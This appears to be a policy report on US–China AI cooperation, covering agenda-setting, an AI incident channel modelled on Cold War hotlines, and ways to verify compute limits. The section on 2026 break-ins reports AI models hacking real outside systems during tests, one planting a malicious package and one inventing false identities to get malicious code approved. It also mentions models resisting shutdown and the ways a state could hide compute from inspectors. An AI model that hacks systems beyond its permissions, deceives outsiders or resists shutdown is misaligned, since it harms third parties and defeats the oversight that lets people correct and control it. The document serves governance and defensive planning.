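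The answers might lead to a conditional agreement, which would be easier to accept than an immediate halt. For example, if a test in either country showed that a frontier model could copy itself out of a secure data centre and resist removal, both governments would pause their largest training runs for 60 days while engineers examined the result. Until a test showed this, the agreement would slow nobody down. Its main weakness is that a company whose model produced such a result would be tempted to hide it, so the governments would still need ways to check.

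### Scoring the six items

An official can make these judgements easier to compare by scoring each item from 0 to 2 on four criteria. An item scores high on shared interest when both governments would benefit, on ease of checking when each can tell whether the other has kept its word, on low disclosure when the item reveals few secrets, and on urgency when a delay of a year or two could make agreement useless. The scores below are illustrative.

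| Item | Shared interest | Ease of checking | Low disclosure | Urgency | Total | Total with urgency doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing methods | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 6 | 7 |
| Dangerous capabilities and non-state groups | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| Human control of military decisions | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| Red lines | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| Model theft | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Limits or a halt | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 |

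Testing methods get a 2 for ease of checking because each country can try the other's method on its own models. A halt gets a 1 for ease of checking because very large training runs need many chips, which can be counted. It gets a 0 for low disclosure because counting those chips would expose much of what each side wants to hide.

With equal weights, testing methods and dangerous capabilities tie for first, and a halt and model theft tie for last. If the official doubles the weight of urgency, dangerous capabilities alone rank first, red lines tie with testing methods, and a halt ties with military decisions. If the official triples the weight instead, a halt scores 8, the same as testing methods and more than military decisions.

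An official who expects superintelligence in 2028 and one who expects it in 2045 could agree on every score in the table and still want different agendas. Small changes in the scores can also change the ranking. The red lines get a 2 for shared interest mainly because of self-copying. An official who thought both governments wanted self-improving AI might give the red lines a 1, which would drop them to joint last under equal weights.

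A more basic flaw is that the method ignores how much harm each item could prevent, so a modest improvement in testing can outscore an agreement that averts a catastrophe. Adding the scores also lets high scores offset a fatal weakness. Human control of military decisions, for example, gets a respectable total even though neither side could check it. The table is therefore better for finding where officials disagree than for choosing the agenda, and they should review any item with a zero before dropping it or relying on it.

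### Starting small or starting with what matters most

Kyle Chan of Brookings wants the two governments to begin with limited sharing and "build this as we go along". Sheehan hopes for something between cooperation and unrestrained competition. Starting small lets officials learn whom they are dealing with, and lets each side see whether the other keeps modest promises before risking larger ones. Chan also thinks that even a limited official dialogue matters, because it shows Chinese experts that their leaders want them to take part.

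Small items could use up the time. If the dialogue took the six items in turn and spent a year on each, it would not get to a halt until December 2031, and Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence in 2028. The 2024 sentence on nuclear weapons took more than a year. Officials also like to report success, so they may keep choosing easy subjects.

The 1963 test ban, which left out underground tests, supports both views. The treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout. It also showed that Washington and Moscow could make a nuclear agreement and keep it, and five years later both signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty. But fallout had been the main cause of public alarm about testing. Once most tests moved underground, the pressure for a complete ban weakened, and the US went on to conduct more tests after the treaty than it had before. The governments declared in the preamble that they would keep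 negotiating to end all tests, but they set no date. They did not complete a treaty banning all tests until 1996, and it has never entered into force.

The choice of small steps matters too. Another joint statement about human control would build little trust, because a government that was only stalling would sign it too. If Chinese and American engineers exchanged a testing method that exposed weaknesses in their own companies' models, each government would learn much more about whether the other was serious.

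The dialogue can cover more than one subject at a time, which removes most of the conflict between the two approaches. Bessent and He could let engineers work on testing methods and dangerous capabilities while two or three senior people from each side discuss superintelligence separately. The smaller group would need a deadline, which the 1963 preamble lacked. Each government might tell the other in writing, by the end of March 2027, what evidence would justify stopping. If discussing a halt proved too sensitive, the group could begin with self-improvement, and the engineers could carry on.

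News of the smaller group could leak, and opponents in Washington might then accuse Bessent of negotiating away the American lead. He could reduce this risk by getting Trump's approval first and telling congressional leaders in private. An official who cannot get that approval should still start on the smaller items, but should not describe them as preparation for superintelligence unless somebody has set a date for discussing it.

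## Setting up a channel for reporting AI incidents

Bessent and He Lifeng can open the incident channel before they settle the rest of the agenda, because their governments agreed in September to create it. Bessent told journalists on 20 September that the US had proposed a notification system for AI incidents that could threaten national security (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). He did not explain how it would work.

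Public descriptions of the channel have varied since then. The White House's summit text, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), did not mention national security and covered AI incidents of any kind. In November, Bessent spoke of quick warnings about serious incidents involving a country's own models, according to EconoTimes.

These versions cover different events. If criminals downloaded a Chinese model and used it to attack American hospitals, the attack would threaten American security, but Beijing might not count it as an incident with a Chinese model, because the developer no longer controls the copy. AsiaOne reports that after the Shenzhen summit, Bessent complained of "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were using. American officials could therefore expect to be warned of such an attack when Chinese officials see no obligation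 to warn them.

In mid-November the governments still had not announced who would staff the line, which incidents would count or what would follow an alert. Bessent had not given a start date either, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026). Berkowitz had pointed out some of these gaps seven weeks earlier. By 5 December neither government had announced that the line was open.

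A separate military line may overlap with the AI incident channel. In September, the US and China also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). If an AI system broke into a military network, officials would need to know which line to use, and the simplest rule would be to use both.

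### What earlier channels carried

During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, American officials needed almost 12 hours to receive and decode one long message from Khrushchev. In June 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a hotline. It carried printed text instead of speech, so leaders had time to think and translators had exact words to work from.

The hotline worked well in its first big test. During the Six-Day War of June 1967, President Johnson and the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, exchanged about 20 messages. When Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the USS *Liberty*, Johnson used the line to tell Kosygin that American aircraft were flying to the ship's aid. Soviet commanders could see the aircraft on radar but not tell why they were there. An AI channel would serve much the same purpose, since a government that finds a foreign AI system in its networks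 can't tell from the intrusion alone whether anyone ordered it.

The 1972 Incidents at Sea agreement between the US and the Soviet Union covered warships and aircraft that harassed each other and sometimes collided. It banned captains from actions such as aiming guns at the other side's ships or staging mock attacks. It also gave them signals to use, and naval attachés passed on complaints. Naval officers from the two countries met about once a year to review incidents, even when relations were poor. Dangerous encounters became less common but did not stop, and in 1988 Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea. The two navies had agreed on what counted as dangerous before the next accident happened, but the US and China have not yet done so for AI.

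The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up in 1987, handle more routine messages. Each country keeps an office open day and night to exchange notices in fixed formats, for example before it launches a missile. Under the New START arms treaty alone, the Americans and Russians had exchanged more than 25,000 notices by early 2023. When Russia suspended its part in the treaty that year, it said it would keep giving notice of missile launches under an older agreement. Routine use kept the staff in practice, and the most useful notices did not depend on New START.

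The centres are also the closest precedent for an AI channel. In 2013 Washington and Moscow agreed to use them for warnings about cyber incidents, and in October 2016 the Obama administration used them to warn Moscow against interfering in the American election. Russia did not visibly disrupt the voting itself, but nobody outside Moscow can tell whether the warning was part of the reason.

American attempts to reach China in a crisis have gone worse. Lim and Kok recall that in 1999, American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after American planes mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. On 1 April 2001, a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane near the island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and the Americans made an emergency landing on the island. The American ambassador and his staff phoned Chinese officials for hours and got no answer,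 and it took about 12 hours to arrange a first meeting. In February 2023, after an American jet shot down a Chinese balloon, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked to speak to China's defence minister on a secure line. China refused, and later said the US had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation.

### The orders behind the line

When the Americans called in 2001 and 2023, the telephones worked, but no one at the Chinese end had permission to talk. The usual explanation is that China's leaders settle their position together before anyone speaks for them, so it is personally safer for a duty officer to let the phone ring than to answer early. China may also have refused the 2023 call on purpose, since it has suspended other channels to show displeasure.

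A message can reach a government without reaching the people who need it. Robert McNamara, the US defense secretary in 1967, recalled that when Kosygin's first hotline message arrived that year, the duty officer phoned him to ask what to do about it. The hotline ended in the Pentagon, and nobody had arranged to connect it to the White House. In January 1995, Russian radar crews spotted a rocket that looked as if it might be a missile from an American submarine, and aides brought President Yeltsin the briefcase used to order a nuclear strike. It was a Norwegian research rocket, and Norway had told Russia about the launch weeks before, but nobody had passed the notice to the radar crews.

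Standing orders deal with these failures by specifying in advance what a duty officer must do without asking for approval. The orders for the AI line could fit on one page. The officer would acknowledge every message, wake the people on a list, pass the technical facts to those who defend the country's networks, and tell the other side when to expect more. Anything that assigns blame, offers help or changes military readiness would need a senior official's approval.

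The two governments' orders for handling incidents have to match. According to EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argues in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the US and China have no shared criteria for when an incident deserves notice and no common understanding of how to respond, so one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack. Sun Chenghao of CISS wants the two governments to agree on contact points, emergency procedures and a way of classifying incidents. He also thinks the channel can work before the two sides trust each other, because they only have to accept that both are vulnerable.

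### Seven design choices

The **threshold** for mandatory reporting should depend mainly on whether an event could harm the other side or be mistaken for an attack. If governments waited for actual harm before reporting a loss of control, the warning would come too late, because it is most useful while the system is still spreading. The threshold should therefore also cover some near misses, such as a model resisting an attempt to shut it down.

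Each government should name one office, open at all hours, as its **contact point**. The American nuclear centre, in the State Department, already works this way, so Washington could give it the AI line instead of building a new duty office at the Treasury. China could choose the Cyberspace Administration or the industry ministry. The offices need not be of the same kind; Moscow ran its nuclear centre from the defence ministry for years without trouble.

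The office can pass on only what companies tell it. Manoj Harjani, an AI governance researcher in Singapore, told Lim and Kok that private companies are missing from the plan. American developers run their own models and will usually be the first to know when something goes wrong. If they aren't required to notify the federal government, an American duty officer may learn of an escaped system from the news.

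The **deadline** therefore has to cover two reports, one from the company to its government and one from that government to the other. American state laws are a useful comparison. From January 2027 New York will give large developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). California allows 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in immediate danger. Since November 2025 Chinese rules on cybersecurity incidents have required most network operators to report serious incidents within four hours, and operators of critical infrastructure within one.

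Investigators can reasonably take 72 hours to examine a failure, but anyone whose networks are at risk needs a warning much sooner. The governments could give a company four hours to call its own government, and that government two more hours to send the others a short alert. A fuller report could follow within 72 hours and a final one within 15 days. Early alerts will contain mistakes, so the sender must be able to correct them without embarrassment.

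The **minimum content** of a message should be whatever the other side needs in order to protect itself and judge intent. An American alert might read like this invented one:

> An AI system run by an American company entered hospital networks in Guangdong at about 03:00 Beijing time. No government agency ordered this. The company has not yet stopped the system. We ask you to disconnect the affected networks and keep their records. We will send another message at 06:00.

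The message leaves out the name of the model, how it got in and how its safeguards failed. To find the intruder, the Chinese defenders would need some technical details, such as the addresses it was using, and the American officer could send those separately. If both sides fill in the same form, translators can prepare most of the wording in advance.

A duty to reply should demand very little, or officials will avoid it. The receiving officer could acknowledge an alert within 15 minutes by sending an agreed phrase, without admitting anything or accepting any explanation of the incident. Within six hours, the government would answer the sender's question or say when it will.

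The channel needs **protection against misuse**. A government might use the details of an alert to attack the system it describes, publish the alert to embarrass the sender, or send a false alert to cover its own attack. The governments could promise to keep messages confidential, use them only for defence, and not treat an alert as an admission of legal fault. Neither could be sure that the other was keeping these promises, which is another reason to keep the messages short.

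AI adds a danger that the Cold War lines did not face. A hacker or an escaped AI system might forge a convincing alert or block a real one. The line should therefore run on equipment with no internet connection, and officers should confirm messages with codes exchanged in person. Embassies similarly delivered the 1963 hotline's coding tapes by hand.

Regular drills help show whether the channel works. Operators of the 1963 hotline sent test messages every hour. If the AI line passes 12 monthly tests in a row, its true failure rate could still be as high as 22% (the upper limit at 95% confidence). A year of weekly tests without a failure would bring this limit below 6%. Some tests should come unannounced at night or on holidays, and once a year both teams should work through a simulated emergency with people from AI companies. Even a perfect record would not show that leaders would let their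 officers answer during a confrontation over Taiwan.

### The 2026 break-ins under two thresholds

Several incidents from 2026 show how much depends on the reporting threshold. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during tests of their hacking ability. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation, but a setup mistake had connected them to the internet. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 put a malicious package in a public software repository, where anyone could download it. Anthropic found that the models had discounted signs that their surroundings were real, but found no attempt at concealment.

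Other developers had similar failures. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had broken into another company during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had broken into three. In June an OpenAI model entered parts of an Australian government website for health statistics during internal training and testing. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records, according to EconoTimes. Lim and Kok report that in July about 700 OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

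Consider two possible rules for when Washington must tell Beijing about such a case.

- **Strict:** send an alert within six hours of discovery if a model has entered a network in the other country, has released something that could spread there, or may still be running out of its developer's control.
- **Loose:** send a report within 72 hours of discovery whenever a model enters or changes an outside system without the owner's permission.

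The table assumes that developers had stopped their models by the time they discovered the break-ins, and that none of the systems was in China.

| Case | Strict rule | Loose rule |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, malicious package in a public repository | Alert within 6 hours | Report within 72 hours |
| Anthropic, the other three cases | Nothing | Three reports within 72 hours |
| Meta, one company | Nothing | Report within 72 hours |
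| Google, three companies | Nothing | One joint report within 72 hours |
| OpenAI, Australian website | Nothing | Report within 72 hours |
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | Probably an alert within 6 hours | Report within 72 hours |

If a company discovered one of these break-ins at 9 a.m. on a Monday, Beijing would receive a strict alert by 3 p.m. that day. A loose report would arrive by 9 a.m. on Thursday, when New York's 72-hour deadline would also expire. A 15-day deadline like California's would give the company until Tuesday of the week after next. Without a channel, Chinese officials could follow Anthropic's cases only through the company's disclosures between 30 July and 9 September.

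California's law might not have covered most of these cases. It treats loss of control as a critical safety incident if it causes death or injury, and none of the companies reported deaths or injuries. It also covers some cases in which a model deceives its own developer. The federal government could copy California's deadlines but would need a much broader definition of an incident.

The strict rule gives two alerts and the loose rule gives eight reports, about two a month from June to September. One official could easily read that many, so overload is a weak argument against the loose rule today. The argument will become stronger if companies run many more agents.

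The victim's location matters more than the severity of the break-in. The OpenAI model did little known damage when it entered the Australian website, and Australia had a better claim than China to an early warning. If the model had entered a Chinese ministry's website instead, Chinese security officials would have seen an American system inside a government network and might well have blamed American intelligence. The strict rule would have required an alert within six hours, even if the model had read nothing secret.

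*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* mentions another case, in which an Anthropic model invented false identities during a British security test and contacted real people to persuade them to approve malicious code. If nobody approved the code, even the loose rule would not cover this case, because the model had not entered any system. A better rule would also cover attempts to deceive outsiders into giving a model access. The governments would also need to decide who reports such a case, since the model was American and the testers were British.

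All these cases came from American companies. Chinese developers may have had fewer accidents because their models are somewhat weaker, or they may have looked less hard for accidents or kept quiet about them. Under the loose rule, a steady flow of American reports and very few Chinese ones would soon make Washington suspicious, perhaps unfairly. Both sides would send so few alerts under the strict rule that neither could learn much from the numbers.

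The governments can avoid some of this trouble by using both rules. The strict rule would apply to the urgent line, where officials have to deal with every message immediately. The loose rule would apply to ordinary reports, which engineers could discuss at the dialogue's regular sessions. If the two sides can agree on only one rule for now, they should choose the strict one, because it covers the incidents that could start a confrontation.

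### Objections

Critics worry that a false alarm could lead a government to shut down networks unnecessarily or prepare for an attack, and that after several false alarms its officers might ignore a real warning. The strict threshold for alerts limits the number of false alarms, and senders can state how sure they are. A government can also respond in proportion, by checking its networks before it disconnects them. Some false alarms will still happen, but a government that receives no alert has to guess what has entered its networks, and that guess may be much more dangerous than a false alarm.

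A more difficult objection is that every alert reveals to a rival that an American company has lost control of a model, and perhaps how capable the model is. When the model has already entered someone else's systems, this admission does little harm, because the victim may find the intruder anyway and American companies have published several such cases themselves. Silence is also risky, since a government caught hiding a break-in will have trouble convincing anyone that it was an accident.

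This answer is much weaker for an accident that stays inside a laboratory. If a Chinese model tried to escape and its developer stopped it in time, Beijing could keep the incident secret, and Washington would probably never know. Reporting it would help American engineers avoid the same failure, but China would gain only goodwill and perhaps a similar report in return. A channel can do little to strengthen that incentive, though it can make reports easier to send.

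The objection best supported by history is that China will not answer in a crisis. Harjani thinks the channel is easily within reach but doubts that the two governments will use it effectively. An unanswered AI alert could still do some good. In 2001 the Americans needed a reply because China was holding their crew and plane. An official who warns Beijing about an escaped AI system mainly needs someone to read the message and protect the networks. Chinese engineers could do that within minutes, while their leaders were still deciding whether to speak to Washington.

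For this to happen, the alert has to reach the engineers directly. If it goes only to a diplomat who must wait for instructions, it could sit unread for 12 hours, as American calls went unanswered in 2001. Each government should have its duty office immediately forward every alert to the team that defends its networks, and should test this step in the weekly drills. The sender would still not know whether the other side believed the explanation, and in a military confrontation that could matter more than the escaped system.

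## Checking whether an agreement is being kept

Two governments can talk about superintelligence without verification, but what they can safely promise each other depends on it. Most of the tools they would need do not yet exist in a form that a suspicious rival would trust. IFP found in 2026 that none of the main technologies was mature and that, by an optimistic count, barely 50 people worldwide were working on them. A reliable agreement made today would probably require large-scale inspections or shutting down data centres.

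In November 2025, Scher and colleagues estimated that chips that report on their own use, securely enough to satisfy a rival state, needed two to five more years of development. Adding the safeguards to existing chips might take another year or two. Even if engineers had started that month, the system would have been ready between late 2028 and late 2032. An official who expects superintelligence in 2028 therefore has to choose promises that can be checked with cruder methods, while one who expects it in 2035 could seek promises that depend on the new chips, provided the work starts soon.

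Each government can do some of the engineering alone, but neither would trust a sealed box that the other had built. In 1974 the US and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting the size of underground nuclear tests. It took effect only in 1990, largely because Washington doubted it could measure Soviet explosions accurately. In 1988 scientists from each country took instruments to the other's test site and measured an explosion there, and two years later the governments agreed on rules for checking compliance. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by Amodo, a hardware company that builds verification tools, cites this joint experiment as a model for AI.

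### What there is to check

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) separates computing that a country declares from computing that it hides. For declared work, inspectors need to know whether a company trained its model as it said, and whether the model has the properties the agreement requires. They also need to know whether known data centres are doing undeclared work, and whether the country has secret data centres. A government that wants to cheat will choose whichever form of cheating the other side is worst at detecting, so close monitoring of known sites achieves little if a country can easily build a secret one.

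Baker and colleagues propose six layers of checking: security features inside chips, taps on the cables between chips, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and intelligence work. They think each layer, once fully developed, could verify compliance on its own, so the system could still work if one failed. They consider only projects that use thousands of chips for months, which leaves out small models and small-scale use of powerful ones.

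### A training run of 10²⁷ operations

Suppose the two governments agree that nobody may use more than 10²⁷ operations to train a model. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for agreements or ways to check them, and two would set their ban at this level.

If one chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, about 40% of the top speed of Nvidia's H100 in a standard number format, it performs about 3.1 × 10²¹ operations in 90 days. The run therefore needs about 320,000 chips. At 1.4 kilowatts each, including a share of the servers and cooling, they draw about 450 megawatts (MW), nearly half the output of a large nuclear reactor.

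A developer that took 360 days would need only about 80,000 chips and 110 MW. But its rival would have four times as long to find the site, and the finished model would be less impressive by then.

Either site would be hard to hide. Epoch AI already publishes estimates of the power and computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centres, using satellite images and building permits. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find sites with as few as 10,000 H100 chips.

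This visibility may not last. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of capability by about two-thirds each year. Chips also do about 1.6 times as much work per watt as they did the year before, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). The table shows what would happen to the 90-day run if both trends continued.

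| Years from now | Operations for the same capability | Today's chips needed | Power with today's chips | Power with improving chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁷ | 320,000 | 450 MW | 450 MW |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁶ | 107,000 | 150 MW | 94 MW |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁶ | 36,000 | 50 MW | 20 MW |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁵ | 12,000 | 17 MW | 4 MW |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | 4,000 | 6 MW | 0.9 MW |

Satellite searches become unreliable for sites that use about 10 MW or less. The run's power requirement would fall to that level in three and a half years with today's chips, or in about two and a half with improving ones. If AI doubled the pace of algorithmic progress, so that the requirement fell to a ninth of its previous level each year, this would take under two years even without better chips. Governments could lower the legal limit to keep up, but they would then have to find smaller and smaller sites.

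### Finding the chips

To count chips, inspectors would record each chip's serial number at the factory, track it through packaging, sale and installation, and compare their records with the chips they found in data centres. This is practical because a few companies dominate the supply chain. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced processors, three companies make the special memory they need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced chip-printing machines.

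The method misses chips that people bought or smuggled before the counting began, and chips from factories outside the scheme. Huawei's attempt to build a complete supply chain inside China makes the second gap more important. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They think researchers could trace many of the rest, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. The 90-day run needs about a third of that million, so sales records alone cannot rule out such a run.

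The United States could test ways of checking an agreement by first using them to enforce its export controls. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests inspecting data centres by video, checking whether a buyer's stated use fits its business, and auditing how much computing power cloud companies supply to each customer. Washington could use such audits now to enforce the November chip rule. But if Chinese officials first encounter these methods as a way of enforcing sanctions, they may be less willing to accept them in an agreement between equals.

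Satellite analysts look for cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100s fits in a fairly small building of about 2,000 square metres but needs large cooling towers or chillers, which few buildings of that size have. With 1,000 chips, the cooling equipment looks like a hospital's or a supermarket's, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a test in which a program found every data centre above 10 MW in satellite images and missed all four smaller ones. Four is a very small sample, and intelligence agencies may do better, but nobody was trying to hide those buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips if a state makes a serious effort to conceal them.

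Electricity records can reveal a data centre because it draws nearly the same power day and night, but aluminium smelters, chemical plants and cryptocurrency mines show the same pattern. A foreign government would also need the local utility's cooperation, and a cheating state could falsify the records or generate the power itself. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* points out that the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to a few hundred megawatts.

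A developer could also split a training run among many sites. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) examines hidden sites that share a building or power connection with a business using at least five times as much electricity as the site. A 10 MW site would need a host using at least 50 MW, such as a large factory, but many more businesses could hide a 1 MW site. The paper also examines how many random inspections would give a 95% chance of finding at least one hidden site.

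Suppose, with invented numbers, that a state splits the 450 MW run among 45 sites of 10 MW, hidden among 1,000 possible hosts. Inspectors who always recognise a hidden site would need about 63 visits. If the state instead uses 450 sites of 1 MW among 50,000 possible hosts, they would need about 330. Splitting the run into smaller sites makes the search harder, but the state must then connect, staff and hide hundreds of them, and the discovery of one could expose the others.

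### Seeing what the chips are doing

The simplest way to hide a forbidden run is to do it inside a declared data centre. A country with 2,000 MW of declared AI data centres could do the 90-day run with less than a quarter of that capacity, and outside images would not reveal it. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* reports that, according to Epoch AI, even a perfect analysis of a data centre can fail to show who is using it.

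Developers also use a lot of computing power outside training, to answer customers and run experiments. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task and learns from the best ones, which means much of this training resembles ordinary use. Models can also solve harder problems when they use more computing power on each answer, which a cap on training does not cover. Scher and colleagues think it is much easier to tell whether someone is creating a new model than whether an existing one is doing dangerous research.

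On-site inspectors can count chips, check serial numbers, install cameras and confirm that machines are switched off. They cannot tell what a rack of chips is computing by looking at it. Their presence also worries the owner, who may suspect them of stealing secrets. Devices could help with both problems. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes one design, which would work in four steps:

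1. Taps on every cable between the cluster and the outside world calculate a hash of the data passing through. A hash is a short code that changes if anyone alters the data.
2. The data centre's owner keeps the data, and the inspectors keep only the hashes.
3. Later, an auditor picks some of the hashes and asks for the matching data.
4. A computing facility that protects the owner's secrets confirms that the data match the hashes and checks whether the work was allowed.

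The owner can't predict which data the auditor will ask for, so running any forbidden job risks detection. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* also proposes a gateway device to block hidden signals that hashes would miss, but the method can't find a cluster that has no taps.

Power meters provide a separate check. If the declared work accounts for only 70 MW of the 100 MW a site is using, inspectors can ask about the rest. The estimate of how much power the declared work needs has a margin of error, so a small undeclared job could go unnoticed. Inspectors could also rerun a sample of the declared work to see whether they get the same result.

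Chips that report on themselves could reveal the most. In *Keep the Future Human* (2023), Anthony Aguirre proposes that they send usage figures both to the organisation that holds them and directly to an international agency. But Baker and colleagues warn of severe security problems, including suppliers that one side does not trust. China would have good reason to worry about an American chip that reports to foreigners, especially if the same feature could switch the chip off.

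### People and finished models

Whistleblowers and interviews can expose violations that leave no physical trace. Baker and colleagues consider these methods simple enough to start with little preparation, but they don't know how well the methods would work. That depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are.

Suppose a secret project employs 500 people, and each has a 0.5% chance of reporting it in a given year. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one reports it that year is 92%. If fear of prison cuts each person's chance to 0.1%, the overall chance falls to 39%. If AI then does most of the research and the project needs only 50 people, the overall chance falls to 5%. The Soviet biological weapons programme employed tens of thousands of people and ran for about 15 years before a senior defector exposed its size to the West.

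Intelligence agencies can look for violations without the other side's permission, and IFP expects them to play a large part in checking any agreement that governments reach before better devices are ready. But a government may not want to reveal how it learned of a violation, which makes it harder to persuade other countries that the violation happened.

Tests of finished models are useful for checking promises about what a model can do, such as a promise that it will not help anyone make a biological weapon. But MIRI's *Summary* (2026) notes that a developer might submit a weaker model than the one it uses, and that models are improving faster than evaluators' ability to test them. Evaluators also cannot test a model that the developer keeps secret.

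### The checks in MIRI's draft agreement

Scher and colleagues' draft combines most of these methods. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a thousandth of the limit in the example. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ could go ahead only after American and Chinese inspectors at the site had approved them in writing.

Within 120 days, each country would move every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s into declared sites and provide a register of the chips, which it would update at least every 90 days. Owners would give 14 days' notice before moving chips. Inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to the data centre, and factories they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. If inspectors could not tell what a data centre's chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

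Better algorithms could undermine all these limits, so the draft also restricts research. American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, track where they worked and place auditors in high-risk organisations.

The limit of 16 chips follows from the training limits. Sixteen H100s would take about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴. But a developer could do the larger run in 90 days with about 320 of the chips in the example. The site would draw less than half a megawatt, and satellites would not detect it. The draft relies mainly on each country's own police, reporting laws and sales records to find sites that small. Scher and colleagues concede that a government could deliberately undermine the search in its own territory. They add foreign intelligence and short-notice inspections of suspicious sites, but the US and China could each veto an inspection.

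Military and intelligence data centres are another weak point. The draft allows less intrusive checks there because neither country would sign otherwise, but these sites are also where a government would be most likely to put a secret project.

### Which methods are ready

*Verification methods for international AI agreements*, a 2024 study, sorts methods partly by how much access the suspected country must grant. This helps with planning because a government can start immediately on those that don't need that country's permission.

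| Method | Does it need the other side's consent? | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | No | Ready for sites above about 10 MW |
| Intelligence work | No | Ready, with uncertain results |
| Chip production and sales records | Partly | Usable for known suppliers, weak for old stock and Chinese-made chips |
| Electricity records | Yes, in practice | Usable, but easy for a state to falsify |
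| Interviews and whistleblower protection | Mostly | Could start within months |
| On-site inspection | Yes | Nuclear inspectors provide a model, but AI has no inspectorate or agreed rules |
| Tests of finished models | Yes, unless the weights are public | Usable for some dangers, with no secure way to prove which model is running |
| Cable taps and power meters | Yes | Small pilots |
| Chips that report on their own use | Yes | Years away in a form that would resist a determined state |

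The pilots are very small compared with a data centre. Amodo is using a single rack of Nvidia chips to test cable taps and the rerunning of work. Amodo also describes a trial by the startup Lucid Computing, in which a government-funded team tries to defeat the equipment and publishes the results, including failures. IFP proposes larger trials on equipment supplied by industry, in which philanthropists would fund prizes for teams that break a mock agreement without getting caught.

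*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), by Ben Harack and colleagues at Oxford, is more optimistic about the pace, concluding that governments could check compliance with rules on data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. They would need to install special-purpose devices in the data centres and build a shared facility that both sides had inspected. Bessent and He could test part of this cheaply by having American and Chinese engineers try to fool each other's equipment on one rack of older chips.

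Until such tools are ready, inspectors can confirm that a data centre is off far more easily than they can confirm that it is serving customers and not training a forbidden model. IFP therefore warns that without better technology, "pacing" AI development could mean pausing it. This gives companies that oppose a pause a reason to pay for verification research.

### Matching checks to the agenda

| Subject | Checking it requires | Can governments do it now? |
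|---|---|---|
| Incident channel | Test messages only | Yes |
| Exchange of testing methods | None, since each side can try a method on its own models | Yes |
| Keeping dangerous capabilities from non-state groups | Tests of the models people can actually use | Yes for public weights, partly for others |
| Securing models against theft | Outside audits and practice attacks | Partly, if companies admit auditors |
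| Human control of major military decisions | Access to weapons software and command systems | No |
| Red line on self-copying | Tests in a sealed environment, with proof of which model took them | Partly |
| Red line on self-improvement | Continuous monitoring of research computing, plus interviews | No |
| Cap on training | Chip counts, searches for hidden sites and monitoring of known ones | Only for very large runs, with intrusive inspections |
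| Halt on superintelligence | The same, plus checks on research and on the use of existing models | Only crudely, by switching off large sites |

Promises about public models are relatively easy to check. If the Chinese government promised that Chinese companies would remove weapons knowledge from the models they publish, American engineers could download the models and test them without visiting China. Chinese engineers could not do the same with most leading American models, because their developers keep the weights secret. An American delegation that wants this promise should expect China to ask for equivalent access.

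Harack and colleagues expect severe political obstacles to detailed rules on AI in weapons, because no army will let a rival read its software. A promise about human control would therefore have to be accepted without checks.

### If cheating on software is impossible to catch

Sceptics argue that arms control worked because missiles are large and few, whereas software has no physical size. A better training method can fit on a few pages, and a researcher can memorise it and carry it across a border. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed for a given result about sevenfold, equal to roughly two years of ordinary progress. If a Chinese or American laboratory secretly made a similar discovery, it could stay under an agreed computing limit and still build a much more capable model, and inspectors could not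 prove that no such discovery had been made.

The sceptics are right about ideas, but a developer still needs chips to turn an idea into a frontier model. Verification also does not have to catch every violation. It has to make cheating a bad bet. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* gives the standard condition, under which a rational government cheats only if

*p × P < (1 − p) × G*

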